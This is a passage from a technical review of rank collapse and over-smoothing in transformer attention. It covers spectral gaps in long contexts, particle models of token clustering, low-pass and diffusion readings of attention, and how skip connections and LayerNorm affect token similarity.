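Rank can collapse with width, meaning the number of tokens n, as well as with depth. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) identify this rank collapse in width in *Mind the Gap*. They consider an untrained attention layer with random weights and perpendicular input tokens of length one. As n grows, the largest singular value of M tends to 1, while the second largest shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This widening spectral gap means the layer transmits one direction, the average over all tokens, far more strongly than any other. They prove that the stable rank of X Xᵀ after the layer tends to 1 as n grows.

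This does not mean that one layer makes the tokens identical. Each row of M consists of equal weights 1/n plus random fluctuations. The equal weights give every token the same vector, of squared length 1/n. The fluctuations give each token a vector of its own, of squared length σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of n M_ij. The cosine similarity of two tokens is therefore about

```
1 / (1 + σ²)
```

whatever the context length. For normally distributed scores with variance one it is 0.37. The stable rank still tends to 1 because the individual parts spread over about n directions, each of them weak, and the stable rank of X Xᵀ depends on fourth powers of the singular values of X.

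A second random layer shrinks each token's individual part again and leaves the part that all tokens share almost unchanged. Nait Saada and colleagues model deep networks with independent mixing matrices. In that model, the similarity between tokens after two layers is 1/(1 + σ⁴/n), or 0.994 for 512 tokens. So in a long context, tokens become nearly identical after two layers, but not after one.

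Because of the spectral gap, one remedy is to subtract 1/n from every entry of M, which makes the stable rank grow in proportion to n instead of collapsing. In experiments with untrained networks, this worked with and without LayerNorm and skip connections, and it slowed but did not stop the loss of rank with depth. Some of that loss comes from the value matrices rather than from mixing. When Nait Saada and colleagues replaced M with the identity matrix, the stable rank still fell with depth, because multiplying many random value matrices also favours a single direction, which makes tokens proportional to one another but not identical.

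Causal masks weaken the collapse in width too. When all scores are equal, the full attention matrix has rank one, while the squared entries of the causal matrix sum to 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/n, which grows like log n. Li and Yao show that the stable rank of M grows at that rate under a causal mask but stays bounded in full attention. They object that the independent random scores assumed by Nait Saada and colleagues do not reflect the structure of trained models. Li and Yao instead keep the singular values of the score matrix and place them on its diagonal. This is also a strong simplification, because every large score is then a token's attention to itself.

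Training can widen the gaps between scores, but a token with a fixed score advantage still gets less attention weight as the context length n grows. A token whose score is 5 above all others gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens, 0.015 among 10,000 and 0.00015 among a million. Several long-context methods therefore multiply the scores by a factor β_n that increases with n. According to *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT use a factor proportional to log n, and YaRN uses the square of log n.

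They explain the logarithm with a model in which all tokens have length one and every pair has the same cosine similarity ρ. Queries, keys and values equal the tokens, and β_n = γ log n. The weight that a token gives itself then compares with the weight it gives all others together as

```
n^γ  :  (n − 1) n^(γρ)
```

The exponents are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ). In the limit of infinite n, a single layer without a skip connection makes all tokens identical if γ is below this critical value, because all the attention goes to other tokens, whereas above it each token attends only to itself. For ρ = 0.5 the critical γ is 2, where one layer raises the similarity to 0.8. The transition is gradual at practical lengths. With the same ρ, a million tokens and γ = 1.9, a third of each token's attention still goes to itself.

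The right factor depends on how many tokens have scores near the top. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) scatter the keys at random over a sphere in d dimensions around a fixed query. A factor β leaves roughly n β^(−(d−1)/2) keys close enough to the query to matter, and this number stays near one if β grows like n^(2/(d−1)). For a million keys in five dimensions, that is 1,000, whereas log n is about 14. Independent, normally distributed scores give another rate, √(log n). Bruno and colleagues attribute the differences to the geometry of the scores, so no single formula is likely to suit every model.

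### Tokens as particles

With too small a factor, attention has another effect in their analysis: when a skip connection adds the output to the token, the update moves it towards regions where tokens are already dense. A separate line of work studies this clustering by treating depth as time and tokens as particles that attract one another. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) contains early theorems of this kind, including one in which tokens gather at the corners of a polytope. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, place the particles on a sphere, as a simple form of LayerNorm would, and let each move according to

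```
dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j M_ij V x_j )          P_i y = y − (x_i · y) x_i

M_ij proportional to exp(β Qx_i · Kx_j)
```

The projection P_i removes the part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere. V is the value matrix, Q and K produce the queries and keys, and a larger β makes attention more selective. This model includes a skip connection, since each token moves from its current position, but it omits feed-forward layers.

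If Q, K and V are all the identity matrix and d is at least three, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting position, for any β. For other Q and K, with V still the identity, Geshkovski and colleagues prove convergence whenever all tokens start in one open hemisphere. They track the token farthest from the centre of the hemisphere. Attention pulls it towards tokens nearer the centre, so the smallest inner product between a token and the central direction never decreases, and it keeps rising until the tokens coincide.

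Random tokens in d dimensions always lie in one hemisphere if there are at most d of them. For d = 768, the probability is still one half at 1,536 tokens but practically zero at 2,000. Trained token vectors often crowd around a common direction, which makes them more likely than random ones to lie in one hemisphere.

Convergence can be very slow. If n tokens start perpendicular to one another, and Q, K and V are all the identity matrix, their cosine similarity initially rises at the rate 2/(e^β + n − 1). For 32 tokens, this is 0.06 per unit of time at β = 1 and 0.00025 at β = 9. In a trained ALBERT model, which reuses its weights in every layer, the similarities between the tokens of one Wikipedia paragraph moved towards 1 over 24 layers, and moved closer when the model was extended to 48 layers.

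### Clusters that last

The tokens usually form several clusters before they collapse to a single point. Tokens within a cluster attend strongly to one another and merge quickly, while the attention weights between distant clusters are exponentially small in β. Similarly, the two tokens that started at r = 2 stayed apart for a hundred layers and then merged in a few. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes abrupt mergers separated by long plateaus, whose duration grows exponentially with β. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) treats this delay as desirable because it postpones complete collapse.

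*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) found the same pattern under a causal mask. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64, the tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150, and these hardly moved until at least time 500. Many of the clusters grew around tokens that had started far from earlier tokens in the sequence. A real model has a limited number of layers, so these temporary clusters may describe it better than the final state does.

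Karagodin and colleagues proved that when V is the identity, all tokens converge to the first one for any Q, K and β. They conjectured that for other V too, the final state depends on V but not on Q, K or β. If V has distinct positive eigenvalues, the first token moves to the direction of the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or to its opposite. They expected all later tokens to end at one of these two points, which would give the token matrix rank one.

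Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved that conjecture with two tokens in the plane. V multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token sits at (1, 0), and the second at (−0.8, 0.6). The query and key weights make the second token attend to itself with weight 2/3 and to the first with weight 1/3, so attention gives it

```
1/3 · (8, 0)  +  2/3 · (−6.4, 1.8)  =  (−1.6, 1.2)  =  2 · (−0.8, 0.6)
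```

This vector points in the token's current direction, so the token stays where it is. The position is also stable, meaning that the token returns to it after a small push. Of 20,000 simulations from random starts, 38% ended in an arrangement of this kind, where the token matrix has rank two at any depth. Yi also constructed a stable arrangement of three clusters, each at least 90 degrees from the others.

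In the plane, with a diagonal and positive definite score matrix, such arrangements can occur only if that matrix weights the second coordinate more heavily than the first by over 1/2. They also require the largest eigenvalue of V to be unique. Yi proves that if it is repeated, and V satisfies a mild condition on its other directions, every resting position other than complete agreement is unstable, because a trapped token can escape along the additional direction. The single-cluster theorems rely on the identity matrix, which has one eigenvalue repeated d times, so they cover a case in which attention cannot hold tokens apart permanently.

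## Attention as a smoothing filter, and when it does not smooth

When attention has a skip connection, the sign of the value weights can determine whether tokens become more or less alike. Two well-known arguments that attention always makes tokens more alike leave out the skip connection. In one, attention is a filter that removes all variation between tokens. In the other, it is a step of gradient descent that evens them out.

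### The low-pass argument

Each column of the token matrix lists the values of one feature across all n tokens. The discrete Fourier transform writes this list as a constant plus waves of different frequencies along the sequence, and a low-pass filter suppresses the high-frequency waves. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) that attention is an extreme low-pass filter, because repeating it enough times leaves only the constant.

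The constant part of X is 1 x̄ᵀ, the mean token repeated n times. Everything else counts as "high-frequency", even the slowest non-constant waves, so the size of the high-frequency part is exactly the token deviation μ(X), which does not change when the tokens are shuffled. The theory is therefore about how far tokens lie from their mean, not about fine detail in an image.

The proof requires only that M is row-stochastic and has no zero entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem on positive matrices, M then has the eigenvalue 1 for the constant pattern, and all its other eigenvalues are smaller in absolute value. Repeated mixing of a column z therefore gives

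```
M^t z  →  1 (πᵀ z)          with πᵀ M = πᵀ
```

where the entries of π are positive and sum to one. Every token ends up with the same weighted average of the original values. The deviation vanishes relative to the constant part unless this average happens to be zero.

Real networks compute a new M in every layer. Wang and colleagues extend their result to L different matrices in a corollary, using the fact that the product of these matrices is also positive with rows that sum to one. Their proof covers a network that repeats the same L layers forever, but not one that keeps adding different layers. Suppose layer t gives each token a share 1 − 2^(−t) of its own vector and a share 2^(−t) of the mean. All attention weights are positive, but the layers multiply each token's deviation from the mean by 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so the deviation approaches about 29% of its original size instead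 of zero. Wu and colleagues exclude this case in their masked-attention theorem by assuming a positive lower bound on the attention weights.

Wang and colleagues also give a bound for a single layer:

```
μ(M X W_V)  ≤  √( n e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) ) · ‖W_V‖ · μ(X)
```

Here α is the largest absolute score, and ‖W_V‖ is the most that the value weights can stretch a vector. The square root in the bound is at least 1, even for uniform attention, which makes all tokens identical in one step. For 200 tokens and α = 1, it is 2.7. The bound can therefore guarantee shrinkage only if the value weights shrink vectors, so it is little use for judging the effect of mixing.

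A single attention step can increase the deviation. For example, a hundred tokens with the values 1, −1 and 98 zeros have a μ of 1.4. If half the tokens attend almost entirely to the first token and the rest to the second, μ rises to about 10. Only applying the same M repeatedly guarantees that the differences eventually disappear.

In *ParaFormer*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) use the bound to argue that full attention smooths more than attention restricted to the edges of a graph. They show that the bound allows more high-frequency signal to survive with restricted attention, but comparing two upper bounds does not establish which network smooths more.

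### AttnScale and FeatScale

To counteract the filter, Wang and colleagues split M into uniform averaging and a remainder, and let training rescale the remainder. Their method, AttnScale, replaces M with

```
M'  =  11ᵀ/n  +  (1 + ω) (M − 11ᵀ/n)
```

Each head in each layer has its own ω, which starts at zero. The rows of M' still sum to one, so the constant pattern keeps its eigenvalue of 1, while AttnScale multiplies all other eigenvalues by 1 + ω. In the three-token example from the first section, those eigenvalues are 1/4. Setting ω = 3 turns M' into the identity matrix, and ω = 7 doubles the deviation in every layer. With ω = 7, M' has 5/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, so the layer no longer computes an average.

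A companion method, FeatScale, leaves M alone and rescales the constant and non-constant parts of the layer's output, with separate factors for each feature.

Both methods improved DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on the ImageNet classification benchmark:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | With AttnScale | With FeatScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 79.8% | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 24 layers | 80.5% | 81.1% | 81.3% |

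If the methods worked mainly by stopping a loss that accumulates with depth, the 24-layer model should have gained more than the shallower one. It gained less, although their training recipes also differed. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that over-smoothing limited these models.

### Attention as a gradient step

Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2023), in *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals*, reached a similar conclusion from image denoising. They start with a quantity that measures how much a signal v varies between related positions x and y:

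```
J(v)  =  ½ ∬ ‖v(x) − v(y)‖² k(x, y) dx dy
```

The kernel k(x, y) sets how strongly a difference between the two positions counts. J is zero if v is constant. For n tokens, the integral becomes a sum with weights a_ij. Each v_i appears in it both as the first and as the second member of a pair, which gives the gradient

```
J  =  ½ Σ_ij a_ij ‖v_i − v_j‖²

∂J/∂v_i  =  Σ_j S_ij (v_i − v_j)          S_ij = a_ij + a_ji
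```

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient from v_i. With the step size 1/Σ_j S_ij, the old v_i cancels out:

```
v_i  −  Σ_j S_ij (v_i − v_j) / Σ_j S_ij   =   Σ_j S_ij v_j / Σ_j S_ij
```

This leaves a weighted average of the value vectors. If S_ij = exp(k_i · k_j / √d_k), where k_i is the key of token i, this average is exactly softmax attention with queries equal to keys.

Repeatedly replacing each token with its attention-weighted average resembles heat diffusion, in which neighbouring points approach a common temperature. *Wavy Transformer* (2025) describes the same process with smaller steps, each moving a token part of the way to that average.

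The derivation requires S to be symmetric, but in ordinary attention the score of token i for token j generally differs from the score of j for i. Nguyen and colleagues replace one set of keys with queries after the derivation. This gives the standard formula, but the update is generally no longer a gradient step on J.

They tested how much the symmetry of the weights matters in a trained DeiT by computing the gradient with symmetric and with asymmetric weights. The two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 on test images, and J fell with depth. These results support the approximation, but not very strongly, because both gradients at token i are proportional to v_i minus some average, and any two broad averages would give similar directions. J also falls when all the vectors become shorter.

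### The random-walk reading

We can also read M_ij as the probability that a random walker jumps from token i to token j. If M stays fixed across layers and the value weights are the identity, the vector of token i after t layers is the expected value of v at the position of a walker who starts at token i and makes t jumps. Because every jump has a positive probability, the distribution of the walker's position depends less and less on the starting token as t grows. In the long run, the walker spends a fraction π_j of the time at token j, and all token vectors converge to Σ_j π_j v_j.

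Suppose that in every layer, the first of two tokens gives weight 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the second, while the second gives 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to itself. A random walk with these transition probabilities spends three quarters of its time at the first token in the long run. If the tokens start with values 4 and 0, each layer reduces their difference to 60% of what it was, and both values converge to 3 rather than to the plain mean of 2.

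In the symmetric case, π_j is proportional to Σ_l S_jl, so tokens with strong links to many others have the most influence on the common value. Under a causal mask, the random walk can only stay in place or move to earlier tokens, so it ends at the first token.

### How NeuTRENO holds tokens back

Denoising methods avoid a completely flat image by adding a fidelity term, which penalises distance from the observed signal. Nguyen and colleagues add such a term to J and use the first layer's value vectors v_i⁰ as the signal. The gradient step then becomes their modified attention, NeuTRENO:

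```
output_i  =  Σ_j M_ij v_j  +  c (v_i⁰ − v_i)
```

The constant c controls how strongly the first-layer values affect the output. With M fixed and no other weights, a pattern with eigenvalue λ settles at c / (1 − λ + c) times its first-layer size if λ and c differ by less than 1. In the three-token example with c = 1/4, the deviation stays at a quarter of its original size at every depth instead of shrinking further.

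In the baseline DeiT, the average cosine similarity reached about 0.9 in the last two layers, and NeuTRENO lowered it considerably. NeuTRENO also raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.17% to 73.01%, compared with 72.35% for FeatScale on the same baseline. On the text corpus WikiText-103, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 34.29 to 33.70. However, NeuTRENO's new term also gives every layer direct access to the first layer's values, which could help for reasons unrelated to smoothing.

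### The sign of the value weights

Wang and colleagues considered skip connections and still called the dilution of high frequencies "inevitable". They argued that a skip connection amplifies the constant and the rest by the same factor. Dovonon and colleagues show that the factors can differ. They study the layer

```
X_new  =  X + M X H
```

where H is the product of the value weights and the output projection, and both M and H stay the same at every depth. An eigenvector of M is a pattern across the tokens, which mixing multiplies by λ. An eigenvector of H is a direction in feature space, which the weights multiply by η. The whole layer multiplies the combination of the two by

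```
1 + η λ
```

As depth increases, the pattern with the largest absolute factor dominates. The constant pattern has λ = 1, so its factor is 1 + η. If η is positive, no other pattern can grow faster. If η is slightly negative, the layer shrinks the constant pattern more than it shrinks the others.

When two tokens each hold a single number, H is a number h. The difference between the tokens has λ = 1/2 if each token gives itself a weight of 3/4, and λ = −1/2 if each gives itself a weight of 1/4.

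| Weight on itself | h | Mean, per layer | Difference, per layer | Difference relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | +1/2 | × 1.5 | × 1.25 | × 0.83 |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | × 0.5 | × 0.75 | × 1.5 |
| 1/4 | +1/2 | × 1.5 | × 0.75 | × 0.5 |
| 1/4 | −1/2 | × 0.5 | × 1.25 | × 2.5 |

With a weight of 1/4, the sign of h determines whether the mean or the difference grows. With a weight of 3/4, it determines which of them grows relative to the other. In this second case, starting from 3 and 1, ten layers with h = +1/2 produce 124.6 and 106.0, which are further apart than the starting values but proportionally closer. Ten layers with h = −1/2 produce 0.058 and −0.054, which are closer together but have opposite signs. The unnormalised deviation μ is misleading in both cases because it grows in the first, where the values become relatively more alike, and shrinks in the second, where they become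 relatively less alike.

A negative h works like the sharpening tool in photo software, which subtracts a blurred copy from the image. If h is too negative, however, the mean dominates again. At h = −3 and a weight of 3/4, for example, each layer multiplies the mean by −2 and the difference by −0.5. For any M with positive entries and real eigenvalues, Dovonon and colleagues prove that a non-constant pattern dominates if all eigenvalues of H lie in [−1, 0). If all are positive, the constant pattern dominates.

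Without the skip connection, the factor becomes ηλ, and the constant pattern dominates whatever the sign of η, as the low-pass argument predicts. The two sides therefore disagree only about networks that have both a skip connection and negative eigenvalues of H.

The objection is stronger against identical tokens than against rank one, because a higher rank requires several combinations to tie for the largest factor.

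The proof also treats the eigenvalues of M as real, which is correct when queries equal keys but not in general. For example, M has complex eigenvalues when three tokens are arranged in a circle and each gives weight 0.8 to the next token, 0.1 to itself and 0.1 to the remaining token. The factor 1 + ηλ still applies to these eigenvalues, but the theorem's two cases do not cover them.

### Pretrained models

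Dovonon and colleagues also measured complete models, with feed-forward layers, normalisation and different weights in every layer. In four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, tokens generally became more alike with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small vision transformer trained on the CIFAR100 image dataset, tokens became less alike by every measure. In Crammed BERT, a language model trained within a day, the measures fluctuated.

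These results show that not every trained transformer smooths steadily, but not that the eigenvalue rule explains the exceptions. The eigenvalues of H tended to be negative in the vision models, which would favour sharpening, yet the ImageNet models smoothed. This may be because a single large positive eigenvalue is enough for the constant pattern to dominate.

A more direct test restricted the eigenvalues to the range from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1 during training. On CIFAR100 the two versions behaved as predicted. On ImageNet the restriction barely affected cosine similarity or the ratio of deviation to mean, though it affected effective rank somewhat in later layers. Dovonon and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm may be responsible, because in many models it acts on the input to attention but not on the skip path, so a negative learned scale reverses the effective sign of H.

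### Replies from large language models

Repeating one M and one H is a severe simplification, and Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, avoid it by analysing a single causal attention step. They hold the tokens and weights fixed and vary attention gradually from no mixing, where each token attends only to itself, to uniform mixing. For tokens that consist of a shared mean plus random individual parts, they derive two conditions using an approximation of the average cosine similarity:

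```
β tr(BW) > 0                     denser attention raises similarity
β tr(BW) + tr(B WᵀW) < 0         denser attention lowers similarity
```

β is the strength of the skip connection, W combines the value and output weights, and B describes how the individual parts vary. The trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If W is a single number h and β is 1, the conditions reduce to h > 0 and −1 < h < 0, much as in the two-token example. Without a skip connection, β is zero and the second condition can never hold.

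Súkeník and colleagues then examined LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. Roughly half of the attention heads met the condition for rising similarity, and few met the condition for falling similarity. In LLaMA3-8B, the value and output weights alone made tokens less similar, but on average, mixing tokens increased similarity slightly more than those weights reduced it. Replacing the actual attention weights with uniform ones raised similarity much further.

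The way to avoid smoothing that Dovonon and colleagues identified is possible but rare in these models. The measurements cover individual heads and leave out the feed-forward layers, so they do not show that the complete models smooth from layer to layer. Some heads also avoid mixing more simply, because each token attends heavily to itself. In Gemma 7B, 9.5% of heads place at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal of the attention matrix, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B.

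The four analyses rest on different assumptions:

| Analysis | Mixing matrix | Value weights | Skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, low-pass limit | One matrix or one block of layers, repeated | Left out, though any fixed weights give the same kind of limit | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues, diffusion | Fixed, and symmetric before normalisation | Identity | None |
| Dovonon and colleagues, escape from smoothing | One matrix, repeated | The same in every layer, with suitable negative eigenvalues | Required |
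| Súkeník and colleagues, effect of denser attention | One step, from no mixing to uniform | Any | Any strength, but required for similarity to fall |

### Filters that can sharpen

Many newer designs still start from the low-pass theorem. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) uses it to motivate a method for discarding image tokens, and *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain* (2025) uses it to motivate a learned filter. An earlier design by Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, shows how such filters work. They replace M with

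```
w_0 I  +  w_1 M  +  w_K M^K
```

where training sets the three coefficients. An eigenvalue λ becomes w_0 + w_1 λ + w_K λ^K. Positive coefficients that sum to one give another weighted average, while negative ones can suppress the constant pattern and preserve differences. To save computation, Choi and colleagues approximate M^K from M and M². Yuan and colleagues use a learned sum of all powers up to K for graph data. They consider image and text models relatively immune to over-smoothing, because low frequencies carry most of the important information there.

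The simplest high-pass filter is I − M, which subtracts the attention-weighted average from each token. *FAiT* (2026) uses gates to combine M and I − M for time-series forecasting. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) inverts the attention filter in the frequency domain and mixes the result with the original filter in proportions that vary across the image.

A layer that contains a high-pass filter can still smooth. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan replaced M with I − M in some or all heads and kept the skip connection. For the two tokens that each put a weight of 3/4 on themselves, such a head and the skip connection together leave the mean unchanged and multiply the difference by 1 + h/2. A positive h sharpens and a negative h smooths, the reverse of ordinary attention.

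Training mostly led to smoothing. In image classifiers, token similarity stayed low in the baseline but rose more steeply with depth as more heads used I − M. ImageNet accuracy still rose from 81.45% to 82.73% when three of the twelve heads in every layer used I − M, and to 82.32% when all twelve did. A language model with 1.45 billion parameters also predicted text better when all its heads used I − M, and its token vectors varied in fewer directions.

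## What skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers change

A skip connection protects the tokens best where attention alone would destroy their differences fastest. Uniform attention, which on its own makes all tokens identical in one step, only adds one shared vector to every token when the layer has a skip connection. If H is again the product of the value weights and the output projection, and R holds the deviations from the mean token x̄, then

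```
X_new  =  X + M X H  =  1 (x̄ᵀ + x̄ᵀ H) + R          (M = 11ᵀ/n)
```

The mean moves, and R stays exactly as it was.

For other attention patterns, Dong and colleagues use their path expansion. With skip connections, one path bypasses every layer and carries X to the output unchanged, but the other paths add to it and can cancel it. For example, if every token attended only to itself and H were −I, X + MXH would be zero. Dong and colleagues therefore prove only that, at any depth, infinitely many choices of weights keep the deviation from falling below its initial value. Their simplest example sets all value weights to zero, so attention contributes nothing. They leave a tight lower bound on the deviation as an open problem.

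### Small weights waste the depth

Zero value weights preserve the tokens by turning the network into the identity, and small weights do nearly the same. Each head outputs weighted averages of the vectors x_j H. If the absolute entries in each column of H sum to at most η, no entry of the head's output can exceed η times the largest entry of X. With L layers of h heads each, the output of the whole network then differs from its input by at most

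```
( (1 + hη)^L − 1 ) · max |X_ij|
```

For 12 layers of 12 heads and η = 0.0001, this is 1.4% of the largest entry. The tokens stay distinct, but a network with a single layer could produce almost the same output, a failure known as layer collapse.

Small weights lead to rank collapse without skip connections and to layer collapse with them, so avoiding both requires large weights. Cirrincione likewise notes that skip connections may not be enough when the weights are near zero. But large weights are not enough either, because without skip connections, uniform attention makes the tokens identical however large the value weights are.

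Transformers can be trained without skip connections. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) describes an earlier method that did so by modifying attention to keep the matrix of inner products between tokens from approaching rank one. In ordinary designs, though, the skip connection seems very important for preventing collapse. In *Force without transmission*, weakening it caused collapse in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters. With the skip connection intact, neither increasing weight decay nor using larger initial weights did.

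### A growing mean can drown the differences

Preserving R is not sufficient if the mean token grows, because the tokens then become more alike in proportion to their length. The speed of this depends on where LayerNorm sits. The original transformer applied it after adding the skip connection (Post-Norm), while most current models apply it only to the input of each attention or feed-forward layer (Pre-Norm):

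```
Post-Norm:   X_new = LN( X + f(X) )
Pre-Norm:    X_new = X + f( LN(X) )
```

An idealised calculation shows the difference. Suppose that attention is uniform, that each layer has new random value weights which preserve vector lengths on average, and that LayerNorm only rescales. Let the tokens start with an average cosine similarity of 0.5, so that half of their squared length belongs to a shared vector and half to individual parts. The individual parts never change. Under Post-Norm, each layer doubles the squared length of the shared part relative to the individual parts. Under Pre-Norm, the token vectors grow but the attention output does not, so each layer matters less than the one before. The average cosine similarity becomes:

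| Position of LayerNorm | 12 layers | 48 layers | 12 layers, attention output × 1/√12 | 48 layers, attention output × 1/√48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Norm | 0.9998 | above 0.999999 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Pre-Norm | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Skip connections alone don't stop an untrained Post-Norm network from collapsing exponentially. Pre-Norm slows the collapse, and scaling down the attention output practically stops it. Training can change these results, for instance by giving H negative eigenvalues that make the mean shrink.

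Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, found a similar contrast in untrained feed-forward blocks without attention. Everett measured the effective rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. This rank describes how many directions of change in one token's vector survive to the output, not how different the tokens are. It collapsed under Post-Norm and levelled off under Pre-Norm. When only every fourth block had a skip connection, the rank fell from block to block and recovered at each skip.

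In this analysis, rank falls quickly when the block's contribution is large relative to the skip path. When the contribution is small, most of the signal bypasses the blocks, and the network behaves like a collection of shallow networks. Everett notes that several theories recommend multiplying each block's output by 1/√L, but that many frontier models don't scale it down, perhaps because they benefit from the stronger contribution.

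Scaling the skip path is risky under Pre-Norm because the scaling factors multiply across layers. After 48 layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer increases a contribution to 97 times its original size, while a factor of 0.9 reduces it to 0.6% of its original size.

Trained models with all the standard components can still have very similar tokens. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained GPT-2 Medium on WikiText-103 and found that the most common cosine similarity between tokens was 1 in both the middle and last layers. They then gave the skip path an adjustable weight and let each layer reuse a running average of earlier attention scores. The similarities dropped sharply, and perplexity fell from 20.85 to 19.61. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much the weighted skip path contributed.

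### The dispute over LayerNorm

Three papers reach seemingly incompatible conclusions about LayerNorm, partly because they ask different questions:

| Paper | Conclusion | Setting | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | It plays no role | Attention without skip connections | Upper bound on the deviation |
| Wu and colleagues | Tokens can still become identical | Orthogonal value matrices, no skip connections | μ(X) as depth grows |
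| Wu and colleagues | Tokens can settle at any rank from one to full | Specially chosen value matrices, causal mask, no skip connections | Rank of the resting positions |
| Cirrincione | It preserves rank exactly | A single application of LayerNorm | Matrix rank and affine rank |

The first conclusion rests on an error. Dong and colleagues wrote the rescaling as a diagonal matrix to the right of the token matrix, where the weight matrices could absorb it. But a matrix on the right rescales features, while LayerNorm rescales tokens. As Wu and colleagues point out, its matrix belongs on the left:

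```
X_new  =  D M X W_V          D_ii = 1 / length of row i of M X W_V
```

No weight matrix can absorb D in this position.

Wu and colleagues first prove that tokens can collapse despite LayerNorm. Suppose that the value matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect all tokens together without stretching anything, and that no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart. Let φ be the smallest cosine between any two tokens. Under a causal mask, every token gives the first token at least some weight ε. If we draw one token according to the attention weights of token i and another according to those of token j, both draws pick the first token with a probability of at least ε². Their cosine is then 1, and otherwise it is at least φ. The average over all draws is the inner product of the two attention outputs, so

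```
φ_new  ≥  ε² + (1 − ε²) φ
```

LayerNorm stretches the averaged vectors back to length one, which can only increase a positive inner product. Each layer therefore multiplies the gap 1 − φ by at most 1 − ε², so the tokens converge exponentially. The proof applies to LayerNorm before or after attention, but not to networks with skip connections.

### How LayerNorm can keep tokens apart

Other value matrices give a different result. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two tokens in the plane, a causal mask and uniform attention. Setting the free parameter in their value matrix to 2 gives

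```
        1     0                    1   2
M  =                       W_V  =
       1/2   1/2                   0   1
```

The first token moves towards (0, 1) or (0, −1). Suppose it has settled at (0, 1) and the second token is at (−0.5, −0.866). Averaging the two gives (−0.25, 0.067), and multiplying by W_V gives (−0.25, −0.433), which is half the second token's original vector. LayerNorm doubles it, so the token returns exactly to where it was, 150 degrees from the first.

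Without LayerNorm to restore the tokens' length, they converge. Each layer halves the difference between the tokens and then multiplies it by W_V. Repeated multiplication by W_V increases the difference only linearly with depth, so the halving still shrinks it towards zero. After ten layers, the second token is at about (−0.0005, 0.988), very close to the first.

With LayerNorm, the outcome depends on where the tokens start. Once the first token is at (0, 1), about 42% of the possible starting directions for the second token lead it to the separated position. From nearly all the others, it also ends up at (0, 1).

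Wu and colleagues generalise the example to more tokens and dimensions. For every rank k from one to the maximum, the same weights allow at least 2^k resting positions of rank k. They also prove, under the simplifying assumption that earlier tokens have already settled when a later one moves, that a set of inputs with positive volume never approaches rank one. They do not prove that typical inputs reach any particular high-rank position. In their simulations, the high-rank positions were stable only in some directions and attracted tokens from relatively small regions.

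They also ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through variants of BERT. In randomly initialised models, adding LayerNorm to the attention layers was enough to keep μ well above zero. In pretrained models, LayerNorm did this only when combined with the other components. Skip connections without LayerNorm made μ unstable in deeper layers, though this may be partly because the vectors grew.

### Exact rank cannot settle it

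Cirrincione examines how LayerNorm affects the rank of a given token matrix. Multiplying each row or each feature by a nonzero number never changes the rank. Subtracting each token's mean also preserves it, unless some linear combination of the tokens has entries that are all equal and nonzero. If no such combination exists, the scaling factors are nonzero and the learned shift is zero, LayerNorm preserves the rank exactly.

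The exception is common in long sequences. If a text has at least as many tokens as each token's vector has entries, their vectors typically span the whole space, including the vector whose entries are all equal. Subtracting the means then reduces the rank by one, which hardly matters when each vector has 768 entries.

The theorem is incorrect as stated for affine rank. The tokens (2, −2, 0), (2, −1, −1) and (2, 0, −2) meet all four of its conditions and lie on a line, so their affine rank is one. LayerNorm maps them to (1.22, −1.22, 0), (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) and (1.22, 0, −1.22), which do not lie on a line, so the affine rank increases to two.

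The affine rank can also fall when the tokens don't meet the conditions. For example, LayerNorm makes the proportional tokens (3, 2), (6, 4) and (9, 6) identical.

Tokens can collapse even when their matrix keeps its exact rank, as the example by Wu and colleagues shows. In their example, M and W_V are both invertible, so a two-token matrix that starts at rank two stays at rank two at every finite depth, with or without LayerNorm. Yet the tokens merge in one case and can stay 150 degrees apart in the other. Cirrincione's conclusion that LayerNorm neither causes nor mitigates rank collapse therefore holds only for exact rank, not for how close the matrix comes to rank one.

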